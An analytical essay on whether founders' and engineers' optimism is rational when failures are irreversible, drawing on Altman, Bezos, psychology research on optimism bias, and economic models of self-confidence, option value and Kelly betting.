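# Is the Optimism of Founders and Engineers Rational When Failures Cannot Be Undone?

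## What the question means

Founders and engineers on large projects often expect more success, and expect it sooner, than the results of similar ventures support. This is an example of what psychologists call optimism bias. People who defend it often concede that the expectation is mistaken, but argue that someone who believes in success works harder and persists for longer, so the belief may be worth having even when the evidence is against it. That defence is most plausible when a person who fails can try again. It is much less clear whether it holds when one failure rules out a second attempt, and the answer depends partly on what counts as optimism and what counts as failure.

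Sam Altman's *How To Be Successful* (2019) makes the founder's case for optimism. Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and went on to lead OpenAI, advises readers to have "almost too much self-belief" and says the most successful people he knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion". He argues that people without self-belief rarely let themselves hold contrarian ideas, which he thinks create most value, and that they struggle to keep up their own morale or their team's. He also says he has never met a very successful pessimist. Altman bases this on watching thousands of founders, but the essay gives no count of equally confident founders who failed. Without one, it is hard to tell whether self-belief leads to success or results from it.

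The essay qualifies its most quotable lines. Altman says that truth-seeking separates self-belief from self-delusion, and recommends listening to criticism on the assumption that it is true. Altman also thinks most people overestimate risk and underestimate reward. If so, more self-belief would bring the average reader's forecast closer to the evidence, and some of the advice would not be recommending a bias. The advice also assumes repeated attempts. Altman describes the entrepreneur's approach as "I will fail many times, and I will be really right once", and recommends looking for small bets that either lose the stake or return it a hundredfold.

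Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, used nearly the same arithmetic in the company's 2015 letter to shareholders. He wrote that a bet with a ten percent chance of paying 100 times the stake is worth taking every time, even though it will fail nine times out of ten. On average, each dollar staked returns ten. A company that can place ten such independent bets has about a 65 percent chance of winning at least once, and with twenty bets the chance is about 88 percent. A company that can place only one has a 90 percent chance of losing it, despite the high average return. Amazon could place many bets, and its Marketplace for outside sellers came after two failed attempts, Auctions and zShops.

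In the same letter, Bezos limits this advice by distinguishing two kinds of decisions. Some are one-way doors, "irreversible or nearly irreversible", and he wanted people to make them slowly and with wide consultation. Most are two-way doors, which a small group can decide quickly because it can reverse them. A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he asked about reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" His main complaint was that large companies treat too many decisions as one-way. He addressed the opposite mistake in a footnote, saying that companies that habitually use the quick process for irreversible decisions "go extinct before they get large". He called this case less interesting and acknowledged some survivorship bias, the distortion from looking only at cases that lasted.

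Bezos was writing about how to make decisions, and his distinction does not settle what anyone should believe. But slow deliberation helps only if the people deliberating can still change their minds, so an optimistic belief that resists bad news removes much of the benefit of going slowly.

### Forecasts, hopes and temperaments

*Rational Optimism* (Wilson and VanderWeele, 2024) adopts two measures of optimism bias from earlier work in psychology. The absolute measure compares a person's expectation with the objective odds, as when a gambler overrates the chance of winning a game. The comparative measure asks people to rate themselves against others. If 70 percent of people think they are less likely to divorce than the average person, some of them must be wrong, provided "average" means the median. This measure needs no objective odds, but it can detect bias only in groups. *Unrealistic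 comparative optimism* (2017) points out that it cannot show whether any one participant is biased, because that person may really be at lower risk than most. Likewise, a founder who expects to do better than most founders may be right, even though they cannot all do so.

A biased belief can be true. According to Bortolotti (2018), in *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, optimistic beliefs are biased when people accept evidence that things will go well and dismiss evidence that they will go badly. A founder can forecast badly and still get rich, so the useful test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an engineer's forecasts are calibrated, about nine in ten of the launches she rates as 90 percent likely to succeed will do so. A single launch can rarely show whether her 90 percent was reasonable, because calibration is measured over many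 forecasts.

The planning fallacy is the narrower error of predicting that one's own task will take less time or money than similar past tasks took, even when one knows that record. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described scientists and writers who underestimate their projects despite long experience of missing deadlines. They also cited a study that found a similar bias in engineers' estimates for repairing power stations. They attributed the error to planners' focus on the parts of the project at hand. Each possible disturbance, such as a late delivery, a strike or bad weather, seems unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial. With ten independent disturbances at 5 percent each, that chance is about 40 percent.

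Forecasting from the details of one's own plan is now called taking the inside view. The outside view starts from how long similar projects took, without trying to guess how this one will go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky thought that padding the inside estimate was rarely enough, because the padded figure stays too close to the original. They also observed that the planning fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating, which suggests that wishful thinking is only part of the cause. That matters for the defence of optimism, because an estimate that is too short because nobody looked at past projects does not obviously make anyone work harder.

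Several other states of mind go by the name of optimism without requiring a false forecast:

- Hope is the clearest case. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* describes optimism as wanting an outcome and believing it more likely than not, whereas many philosophers hold that hope does not depend on probability at all. A patient can hope for a cure and expect to die.
- Confidence in one's skill or effort is a forecast, but it can be a good one. Wilson and VanderWeele set two conditions: the grounds must be true, and they must be in proportion to the task. A founder with several successful companies may have reason to expect another. A fit climber who expects to reach the top of Everest without supplies has true grounds that are far too weak.
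- A cheerful temperament is a general tendency to expect good things. Psychologists measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", and the answers do not reveal whether a person has good reasons.

Wilson and VanderWeele also count as optimism the habit of focusing on the good side of a situation, without predicting anything. Someone told they have a 20 percent chance of recovery may reflect, accurately, that this is better than 5 percent.

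These distinctions matter when reading the evidence that optimism is good for people, because much of it concerns temperament. Bortolotti finds that the benefits of a cheerful disposition are well documented and those of biased beliefs are mixed, and reports that studies have not established how the two are related. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* adds that people with positive expectations may do well partly because they had good reason to expect it. To show that a mistaken belief helped, a researcher has to consider how things actually turned out. Likewise, some confident founders who succeed were probably just well placed.

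### When a belief is useful but unsupported

Philosophers distinguish whether the evidence supports a belief from whether the belief is instrumentally rational, meaning that it serves the holder's goals. Wilson and VanderWeele stress that showing a belief makes people healthier or more successful does not show that the evidence favours it.

Bortolotti describes a case where optimism seems to meet one of the standards but not another. In a study of men tested for HIV, those who knew they carried the virus were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than those who knew they did not. Their optimism was poorly supported, yet it went with healthier habits and less avoidance of the problem. This is a correlation, and men who were already looking after themselves may have become more hopeful as a result. Students who overrated their academic ability felt better at first, but they got no better grades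 than students with realistic expectations and lost interest in their studies over time. Bortolotti concludes that the size of the error matters less than what the belief leads people to do. Optimism helps people when it makes them feel able to act after a setback, but it harms them when it makes them feel invulnerable and so leaves them unprepared.

This is probably the best version of the founder's defence, and economists have used models to work out more exactly when a hopeful false belief is beneficial. But the defence assumes that people can recover from the setback. If optimism helps mainly by getting people back to work after they fail, that benefit disappears when a failure leaves no work to return to, though optimism could still raise effort beforehand.

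### Choosing and carrying out

Beliefs about the odds of success affect both the decision to start a venture or launch a product and the work that follows. An inflated forecast leads people to accept bets they should refuse when they are deciding. Once they are doing the work, it may add effort, which can improve the odds. Altman makes the same distinction when he advises people to think hard about what to work on and, once that is settled, to be "unstoppable" about getting it done. A defender of optimism could accept that decisions need accurate forecasts and reserve the extra self-belief for the work.

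But carrying out a decision involves many further choices. Engineers who have spent two years on a vehicle must still decide whether it is ready to fly, and they make that decision with the beliefs they formed while building it. Wilson and VanderWeele make a similar point about start-ups, where focusing on the good side of things may help a founder persevere but may also keep them working on a bad idea for too long.

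There is some reason to think people can switch between the two attitudes. Bortolotti cites evidence that people are less biased when they have more information and feel accountable for a prediction, and that their optimism tends to fade shortly before they learn a result. Neither finding shows that a team can start doubting again when it decides whether to launch, after it has spent money and announced a date. Optimism may also fade too late, since the launch has usually happened by the time the result is near.

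### How final a failure can be

A failure is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state without unacceptable sacrifice. This definition makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Amazon's letter for 2024 also allows for degrees when it describes a one-way door as "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to walk back through. Ruin is an irreversible failure that also ends the chance to try again.

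A bug in an app is among the milder failures. Engineers patch it, users update, and little is lost but time. A bankruptcy is worse, because the company is gone, but its founder can usually start another. Sam Altman's career shows how well a founder can recover from a failed company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer called Altman's first company a failed start-up. It ended after seven years, when a buyer acquired it mainly to hire its staff. Altman later ran Y Combinator, which had been one of the company's first backers.

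Losing a spacecraft is irreversible in a stricter sense. Nobody can retrieve a probe that has crashed into another planet, though the agency may be able to build a second one, and its engineers can study the data and correct the fault. After a catastrophe with no survivors, nobody remains to learn from the failure or try again. This also affects forecasting, because forecasters improve their calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes, and a process that ends at its first failure supplies only successes until then. A long run of successes may reflect good judgement or luck, and the people involved may find it hard to tell which.

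The same event can also be final for one party and survivable for another. An investor with shares in a hundred start-ups loses little from one bankruptcy, while an employee who put their life's savings into the company may never recover them. A space agency can survive the loss of a vehicle that kills its crew. Instrumental rationality concerns the goals of the person who is optimistic, so a manager's optimism could serve the manager well and still be a disaster for the people who bear the risk. Bezos's remark that big winners pay for many failed experiments applies to whoever owns all the experiments.

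AI companies have to estimate when their safety methods will be ready while building systems that some of their own leaders say could fail irreversibly. Experts disagree about that claim. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wanted to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, before making superintelligence widely available. He expected society to learn from its mistakes after that. The outside view, which bases forecasts on similar past cases, may not help much in estimating when alignment will be solved, because the problem seems to have few, if any, comparable cases. Kahneman and Tversky gave the discovery of a cure for leukemia as an example of a forecast with the same difficulty.

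## Models in which a hopeful false belief pays

The philosopher William James gave a well-known example of a belief that helps make itself true. In a passage from "The Sentiment of Rationality" that Lee (1999) reproduces in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, James imagines climbing in the Alps and reaching a position "from which the only escape is by a terrible leap". He has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, he keeps his footing and may land safely. If he decides it is wrong to believe without evidence, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James used the climber again in a later essay, where he wrote that faith in an uncertain result is often "the only thing that makes the result come true" (*Quotations from "Is Life Worth Living?" by William James*).

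James's climber does not get another try if he misses his leap, yet confidence still seems to be the right attitude. So optimism can be defended even when failure would be ruinous. But the example works because the climber cannot stay where he is. Suppose a confident jumper lands safely 60 percent of the time, a frightened one 30 percent, and anyone who stays on the ledge dies. Confidence then doubles his chance of surviving. Now suppose a rescue party would reach him 90 percent of the time if he waited. Jumping confidently is still better than jumping in fear, but it is much worse than waiting, and confidence makes him more likely to jump. A founder with a week's cash left may be in a similar position to James's climber, but a team that can postpone its launch is not.

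The climber may also not need a false belief. If confidence gives him a 60 percent chance of making the leap, he can believe exactly that and be right. James's climber is "sure" he will not miss, but he needs that false belief only if nothing less than certainty will steady him. Economists have built models in which the false belief itself is useful.

### Confidence as a remedy for weak will

The best known of these models is probably in Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002). They give three reasons why someone might prefer a flattering view of their own ability to an accurate one: it feels good, it helps them convince other people, and it helps them start difficult things and keep going. The second reason surely matters to founders who are raising money, but Bénabou and Tirole concentrate on the third.

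The first model relies on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. Suppose a task takes 40 units of effort today and brings a benefit of 100 later if it succeeds. Planning in advance, a person would want to do it if the chance of success is above 40 percent. When the time comes, present bias shrinks the later benefit to, say, 80, so the person works only if the chance is above 50 percent. Someone with a 45 percent chance will therefore give up on a task they had judged worth doing, but will do it if they overestimate their chance at 55 percent.

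This can make ignorance useful. Suppose a person works because they know only that their chance of success averages 55 percent. Learning the exact figure could save them from a hopeless task if it is 20 percent, but could lead them to give up a worthwhile one if it is 45. Without present bias, they would still do the worthwhile task, so the information would never hurt them. Bénabou and Tirole also prove that if one person would rather not find out, so would anyone who faces the same task with the same willpower and a higher opinion of their own ability, since they have more to lose from the news. If founders resemble the people in this model, the most confident may be the hardest to interest in an outside review.

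People in the model either work or do not, but the size of a helpful bias is easier to see when effort can vary. Suppose a person of ability θ who exerts effort e succeeds with probability θe, success is worth V, and the effort has disutility e²/2. The expected value is θeV − e²/2, which is highest when e = θV. Present bias multiplies the prize by β at the moment of work, so a person who believes their ability is θ̂ chooses e = βθ̂V. This effort is optimal when θ̂ = θ/β, which exceeds θ whenever β < 1. With θ = 0.4, V = 1 and β = 0.8, the most useful belief is θ̂ = 0.5.

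| Believed ability (truth 0.4) | Effort chosen | Chance of success the person expects | Real chance of success | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 13% | 13% | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% | 16% | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 29% | 19% | 0.077 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 51% | 26% | 0.051 |

Believing 0.5 raises the expected value from 0.077 to its maximum of 0.080, a gain of about 4 percent. Believing 0.6 gives no gain, and believing 0.8 lowers the value to 0.051, a loss about eight times the largest possible gain. The helpful range is narrow because this person's will is only slightly weak. For someone with β = 0.5, the accurate belief yields 0.060 and believing 0.8 yields the maximum of 0.080. Since the same exaggeration harms one person and is ideal for another, it is hard to see how general advice to believe in oneself could be right.

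The table also shows why successful people are a poor guide to useful beliefs. The person who believes 0.8 succeeds twice as often as the realist but is worse off, because the extra effort outweighs the gain from the extra successes. Anyone who counted only successes, as Altman does when he says he has never met a very successful pessimist, would conclude that the largest delusion works best. An investor who shares in the prize and does none of the work would have reason to agree. Bénabou and Tirole point out that anyone with a stake in a person's performance has an incentive to build up that person's confidence, so founders have reason to be careful about encouragement from their shareholders.

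A bonus could produce the same effort without the false belief. If a sponsor raised the prize from 1 to 1.25, a person with accurate beliefs and β = 0.8 would also choose an effort of 0.4. But the sponsor would pay the extra 0.25 in 16 percent of cases, or 0.04 on average, for an improvement worth 0.003. Encouraging self-belief would cost the sponsor much less.

Not every kind of optimism has this effect on effort. Sinander (2024), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, distinguishes people who overrate their influence on a result from people who expect too good a result, and calls only the second group optimistic. The belief θ̂ in the example is of the first kind, because it concerns what each unit of effort will achieve. Suppose instead that a founder thinks a rising market adds ten percentage points to the chance of success however hard anyone works. That belief raises the forecast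 but doesn't change the best level of effort. The founder's defence therefore requires people to overrate what their own work can do, which is a narrower error than expecting too good a result.

### When confidence lowers effort

Bénabou and Tirole's result depends on ability and effort being complements, meaning that effort achieves more the more able a person is. They also consider the opposite case, where ability and effort are substitutes and a person who feels able has less reason to work. This typically happens when the reward depends on reaching a fixed standard. A student who needs 60 marks and expects to earn ten an hour will plan six hours of study. If each hour really earns eight, the student gets 48 marks and fails.

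When a task rewards only reaching a set standard, a person with weak will does better to underrate their ability. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain what psychologists call defensive pessimism, as when a student attributes earlier good grades to luck and so keeps studying. Much precautionary work seems to have the same form, since a test programme has to find the serious faults and finding more adds little. An engineer who thinks the design is already sound has less reason to keep testing it. Someone could accept that the people who build and sell a product should be confident and still want pessimists to check it.

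Confidence can also reduce effort by leading people to blame disappointing results on their circumstances. In a 2018 theory by the economists Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, a person overrates their ability and never revises that belief. Their results keep falling short of their expectations, so they conclude that conditions are worse than they are. Effort then looks less worthwhile, so they do less, and their misjudgment of conditions grows with experience.

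Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, tested this with five rounds of verbal reasoning questions. A computer gave credit for half of each participant's correct answers. Participants knew that it rejected a fixed share but not how large the share was, and they saw only their total mark. The researchers classed people as overconfident if they overestimated their score in the first round, and used participants' bids for a fairly marked final test to infer how harsh each person thought the computer was. Overconfident participants cut the time they spent on the questions by about 14 seconds more per round than the others. Their estimate of the share of correct answers that earned credit fell by about 5 percentage points over the experiment.

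This is some evidence for the theory, though Marray and colleagues call the effect small. The figure of 0.05 comes from their statistical model, and a direct comparison of the overconfident participants' beliefs after the first and last rounds found no significant difference. The experiment also did not assign confidence at random, so people who overrated their first score may have lost interest faster for some other reason. Still, the theory identifies a weakness in the simpler model, which assumes that a flattering belief keeps motivating people after the results come in. For example, a founder who is certain of the product may decide that the customers are hopeless.

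### The pleasure of looking forward

Optimism could also be worth having because it is pleasant. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) model people who are happier today if they expect a good tomorrow, but who also act on what they expect. Someone who enjoys believing she will be rich next year will save too little this year, because she cannot keep a second, accurate set of beliefs for making decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker define the best beliefs as those that give the highest average happiness over a lifetime, counting both the anticipation and what happens.

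They find that a small optimistic bias usually makes a person better off, because someone who is choosing well loses very little by changing the choice slightly, while the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the bias. In the effort example, a person with no present bias and a true ability of 0.4 who believes it is 0.41 lowers their real expected value by 0.00005 but raises the value they look forward to by about 0.004, some eighty times as much. The loss catches up quickly as the bias grows, because an error ten times as large causes a loss a hundred times as large.

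Larger stakes also make a given error worse, so in the model the best beliefs are more accurate when mistakes do more harm. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people may behave this way, starting from a hopeful first impression and thinking harder when they have more to lose. They note that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers are very accurate. A founder could not easily use this model to defend a large bias about a decision that might end the company. However, because the model averages happiness over time, a long and hopeful wait can make up for a bad ending. This exception should worry other people, since the average includes only the optimist's happiness.

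This benefit does not depend on anyone working harder, either. In *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations*, an agent who dislikes effort works toward a target, helped or hindered by luck that averages zero. The best plan is to cover half the distance by effort. An agent who values optimism in Brunnermeier and Parker's sense, with nothing to restrain it, will believe that luck will cover the whole distance. The agent then does no work, feels content, and ends up worse off on average.

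Optimism of this kind also affects which projects people choose. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025) describes a wishful thinker who judges each option by the average of its best outcomes and ignores the rest. Suppose a venture has a 10 percent chance of returning five times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns half the stake, so it is a bad bet. A wishful thinker who looks only at the best third of the outcomes will put the chance of success at 30 percent and the average return at one and a half times the stake, and will go ahead. The more a venture's appeal depends on a rare success, the more a wishful thinker will overvalue it. The paper applies the model to entrepreneurs deciding whether to enter a market, where a bias towards long shots seems particularly likely to do damage.

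### Failures that inform other people

An error can also hurt the person who makes it and help everyone watching. Suppose people choose in turn between two options, and each has a private hint that is right 60 percent of the time. Everyone can see earlier choices but not the hints behind them. If the first two people choose the same option, a sensible third person will copy them even when her own hint disagrees, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person is in the same position, and from then on nobody's choice reveals anything new. The first two hints are both wrong 16 percent of the time, and then the whole group chooses the wrong option.

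*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) explains why overconfidence persists although it harms the overconfident. Entrepreneurs in the model trust their own information too much, so they act on it instead of following the herd. Their choices give the group new information, but they make mistakes and "die more frequently". The best share of entrepreneurs balances the information they provide against the rate at which the group loses them, so it is never good for the group if everyone is overconfident.

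Competitors can learn from an overconfident founder's bankruptcy. This may be the best argument for tolerating such founders, but it does not show that any of them is rational, because what competitors learn does not help a founder who wants to do well personally. The argument also holds only if the group survives the mistake, as rivals usually do when a start-up sells an unwanted product.

### Believing something because it is useful

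In these models, a false belief helps only if the believer does not notice the error. The person in the effort example would need to know the true figure, 0.4, to work out that 0.5 is the most helpful belief. Philosophers object more generally that nobody can reason their way to a belief from the fact that it would be useful. A person offered a large prize for believing that a coin landed heads could want to believe it and still have no idea how the coin landed. A founder who said "I believe we will succeed because believing it keeps me going" would give investors a reason to discount the forecast.

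Economists explain in different ways how people can keep a hopeful false belief. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the bias is unconscious and that people cannot detect it. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can forget bad news on purpose, by avoiding reminders or dwelling on praise, and that they know they have this habit. Suppose half of a founder's feedback is bad and she forgets four-fifths of that half. She will remember no bad news 90 percent of the time, but the feedback will actually have been good in only five out of nine of those cases. If she knows her own habits, she can't fully believe good news even when it is true. Bénabou and Tirole compare someone in this position to a ruler whose courtiers dare not report anything unpleasant. They find that such self-deception can help when tasks are very hard and willpower is weak, but does harm when tasks are only moderately hard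 and willpower is fairly strong. People may deceive themselves even in the second case, because they cannot commit themselves not to.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this a rational person could accept. Bortolotti judges optimistic beliefs largely by whether they help people to act. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, want to defend perseverance without counting usefulness as a reason for belief. They think people often give up because setbacks convince them that they will fail, so perseverance depends partly on how a person responds to evidence. They argue that rational people can differ in how much evidence they need before changing their minds, and that practical goals may influence this threshold within limits set by the pursuit of truth.

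Morton and Paul think the threshold should go up once a person has committed to something difficult. A student who has not chosen a subject can reasonably rule out English after one disastrous paper. Once she has chosen physics, she should not conclude from one bad exam that she cannot do it. She still takes the exam seriously and changes how she studies, and if bad results continue, she should at some point lower her expectations sharply. The higher threshold does not apply to evidence she had before committing, so an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes cannot justify expecting a world-class running career by resolving to have one. Morton and Paul say explicitly that their account rules out delusive optimism, even where it would be useful.

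This is a much weaker defence than the one founders usually offer. It supports being slow to give up on a reasonable forecast, but not holding one that was inflated from the start. It also seems to depend on how harmful failure would be. Morton and Paul suggest that people living in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better to be more sensitive to new evidence, and the same could be true of anyone whom failure would harm badly. They also say that people should require more evidence when it is very important to be right. This advice is of limited help, because an engineer who already believes that a vehicle is safe might take it as a reason to demand more proof of danger.

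*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that the account does not make clear how a person's thinking before a commitment fits with her thinking after it. A report that would have stopped a founder on Monday may not make her quit on Wednesday, although she has only signed the papers in between. Morton and Paul would answer that she now has a reason to guard against losing heart too early, which an uncommitted person does not have. That answer is fair when success requires perseverance, but much less convincing when the next step is a separate decision and losing heart would only mean refusing it.

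Other philosophers doubt that perseverance needs an optimistic forecast. *Gritty faith* (2018) treats faith as a form of perseverance and draws on accounts in which a person can have faith in something without believing it. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) explains perseverance by hope, whereas Morton and Paul explain it by resilience in the face of evidence. In the effort example, a person sustained by faith or hope would keep the accurate belief of 0.4 and give the distant prize more weight, raising β towards 1. They would choose the best effort and could still answer honestly when asked about the odds. If people can do this, the false belief is unnecessary even where it helps.

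## Models of what irreversibility changes

In the effort example, a slightly inflated belief does little harm, because working a little too hard is almost as good as working the right amount. But irreversible decisions are often all or nothing. A company either launches a product or holds it back, so a small error in its forecast may make no difference or may do great harm.

### The value of waiting

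Suppose a company has built a system and does not know whether it is safe. To use illustrative numbers, launching gains 1 if the system is safe and permanently loses 9 if it is not. The company can instead give up, which gains and loses nothing, or run a test that shows for certain whether the system is safe, though the delay loses 0.5. If the chance of safety is p, launching untested is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average. Testing first is worth p − 0.5 on average, because the company then launches only if the system is safe.

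Suppose the true chance of success is 0.85, but the founder believes it is 0.95. She expects a payoff of 0.5 from launching and 0.45 from testing, so she launches. At the true chance, the expected payoff from launching is −0.5. A calibrated founder would test and gain 0.35 on average, so her optimism lowers her expected payoff by 0.85.

Now suppose that failure costs only 0.5, because the company can withdraw the product and refund its customers, and that the test costs 0.1. The founder and the calibrated person both correctly launch without testing, so the founder's bias causes no loss.

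| Choice | What the founder expects | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 9: launch untested | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Failure costs 9: test first, for 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.35 |
| Failure costs 0.5: launch untested | +0.925 | +0.775 |
| Failure costs 0.5: test first, for 0.1 | +0.85 | +0.75 |

Testing is better than launching untested when the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p) times the cost of failure, exceeds the price of the test. When failure costs 9, the company should test at any p between 0.5 and about 0.944. A founder who believed p was 0.94 when it was really 0.85 would still test, so her exaggeration of nine percentage points would do no harm. One more point would lead her to skip the test and would lower her expected payoff by 0.85. A founder who does not know how biased she is cannot tell whether her exaggeration is large enough to change the decision.

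Optimism could still help if the founder's confidence made her team work harder and so made the system safer. But the extra effort would have to raise the true chance of safety from 0.85 to 0.935, removing more than half of the risk of failure, before an untested launch did as well as the calibrated person's test. Even then, the company would do better to test, which would be worth 0.435.

Economists first worked out this kind of reasoning for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied decisions that permanently change the environment when nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the choice open as

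E[max(B)] − max(E[B]),

where B stands for the benefit of each option. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the result for someone who has to pick before learning them. In the launch example the difference is really 0.85, but the founder calculates it as 0.45, because someone who is nearly sure of the answer sees little point in finding out. The test costs 0.5, which is less than the information is worth and more than she thinks it is worth.

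Fisher points out that this value is never negative and does not depend on disliking risk, so someone who cares only about average results should still test. He also argues that it is equivalent to the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes the two. The environmental measure is the value of learning, given that one waits, and Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting. In the launch example, the first is 0.85 and the second is 0.35.

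Waiting can be right even when acting at once would be profitable. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a firm that can build a factory for $800 to make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 on average. An owner who believed the chance of a rise was above 88 percent would build at once. If the real chance were 50 percent, this optimism would cost the owner $86 on average.

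Waiting has this value only if the investment is irreversible and the firm can still invest later. If the company in the launch example could undo a bad launch at no cost, launching untested would be worth 0.85 and testing first only 0.35, so it should launch at once. Bernanke (1980) states in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should invest in an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

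The result is less general when people can choose how much to invest. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, irreversibility favours holding back in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not for people who strongly prefer steady consumption over time. Imperfect tests also weaken the case for waiting. In the launch example, a test that missed more than about a quarter of unsafe systems would not be worth running. Someone with calibrated beliefs would then give up the project, because launching untested would still be a mistake.

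### When delay is also irreversible

Founders often object that waiting closes options too. A rival may take the market, a patent may expire, or the company may run out of cash. The OECD likewise notes in its account of option value that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. Pindyck accepts the point for firms and says irreversibility matters less to the decision when there is less time to delay or delay costs more.

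The risk of losing an opportunity is a reason to hurry only if the opportunity is worth taking without waiting to learn more. If the choice is now or never, Pindyck's factory owner should build, because building now is worth $300 and never building is worth nothing, but the company in the launch example should not launch, because its untested launch is worth −0.5.

The objection is much stronger when waiting is itself harmful. Patients may die while a medicine is delayed, or a rival may release something more dangerous. Suppose an immediate launch would prevent an expected loss of D that neither testing nor giving up would prevent. Testing is then worth 0.35 − D and launching is still worth −0.5, so launching is better if D exceeds 0.85. If the harm is another loss of 9, launching is better when delay raises the probability of that harm by more than about 9.4 percentage points. At 12 points,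 testing is worth −0.73 and the company should launch. James's climber is in this position, since staying on the ledge will kill him.

The calibrated person also launches in that case, so the objection changes which action is best but gives no one a reason to be optimistic. It also adds another estimate that people can get wrong. Suppose delay raises the chance of the other catastrophe by 2 points, but a founder thinks it raises it by 12. She will launch even if she judges her own system correctly at 0.85, and will get −0.5 where testing would have given her 0.17. A founder who is too optimistic about her own product and too pessimistic about her rivals makes two errors that both favour launching. The argument also fails if the rival will go ahead whatever she does, because her launch then prevents nothing.

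### Losses that carry over

Bezos's bets with a 10 percent chance of a hundredfold return are attractive only to a company that can survive losing most of them, which depends on how much it stakes each time. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the best stake for a gambler who reinvests his winnings. Suppose the gambler can bet repeatedly at even money and wins with probability p. If he always stakes a fraction f of his wealth, each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many bets it grows at a rate of

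g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest when f = 2p − 1. With an illustrative p of 0.55, the gambler should stake 10 percent, and his wealth will grow by about 0.5 percent per bet.

Someone who believes p is 0.65 stakes 30 percent of his wealth and expects it to grow by 4.6 percent per bet, but it shrinks by about 1.6 percent.

Someone can lose steadily on a bet that favours him, because a 30 percent gain followed by a 30 percent loss leaves him with 91 percent of what he had. In 100 bets he will typically have 55 wins and 45 losses, which make 45 such pairs and ten extra wins. The pairs reduce his money to about 1.4 percent of the original sum, and the extra wins multiply what remains by about 14, which leaves him with about a fifth of what he started with.

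| Believed chance of winning (truth 55%) | Stake | Growth per bet he expects | Real growth per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.1% | +0.4% | 146 |
| 55% | 10% | +0.5% | +0.5% | 165 |
| 60% | 20% | +2.0% | about 0% | 99 |
| 65% | 30% | +4.6% | −1.6% | 20 |

An error of five points in either direction removes all the growth. A gambler who underrates the bet by more than that declines it and keeps his money, but one who overrates it by more loses money, and the larger his error, the faster he loses. Edward Thorp, a mathematician who used Kelly's rule at blackjack and then in the stock market, therefore advises staking less than the formula recommends. Thorp (2006), *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, argues that investors are more likely to overestimate their advantage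 than to underestimate it. Staking half the recommended amount gives up about a quarter of the growth but cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting money from one in two to one in eight.

These results depend on what the gambler wants. The average wealth of people who stake 30 percent grows by 3 percent per bet, reaching 19 times the original sum after 100 bets, compared with 2.7 times for people who stake 10 percent. But a few extraordinary winning streaks account for most of that higher average, and about seven in ten of the people who stake 30 percent lose money. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* gives a more extreme case, with one bet a day for 20 days and a two-thirds chance of winning each. Staking everything each day yields an average of 315 times the original sum but ends in ruin 99.97 percent of the time. A person who cared only about average wealth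 would stake everything whether he believed his chance of winning was 55 percent or 65 percent, so by his own standard the bias would do him no harm.

The economist Paul Samuelson made the related criticism that Kelly's rule is best only for people who value money in one particular way. Ziemba (2016) accepts this in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, and agrees that the rule does not guarantee a good result in any finite time. He describes a simulation in which an investor made 700 bets, each with an average return of 14 percent on the amount staked. In the worst of 1,000 runs, following the rule turned $1,000 into $18. So even a calibrated person who follows the rule can lose nearly everything, but betting more than it recommends adds risk without adding growth.

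Kelly gave an example where his rule would be wrong. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, he should choose the bet with the highest average return. A large company that makes small, separate bets is close to this position, and so is an investor in many start-ups, but a founder who puts everything she has into each venture is not.

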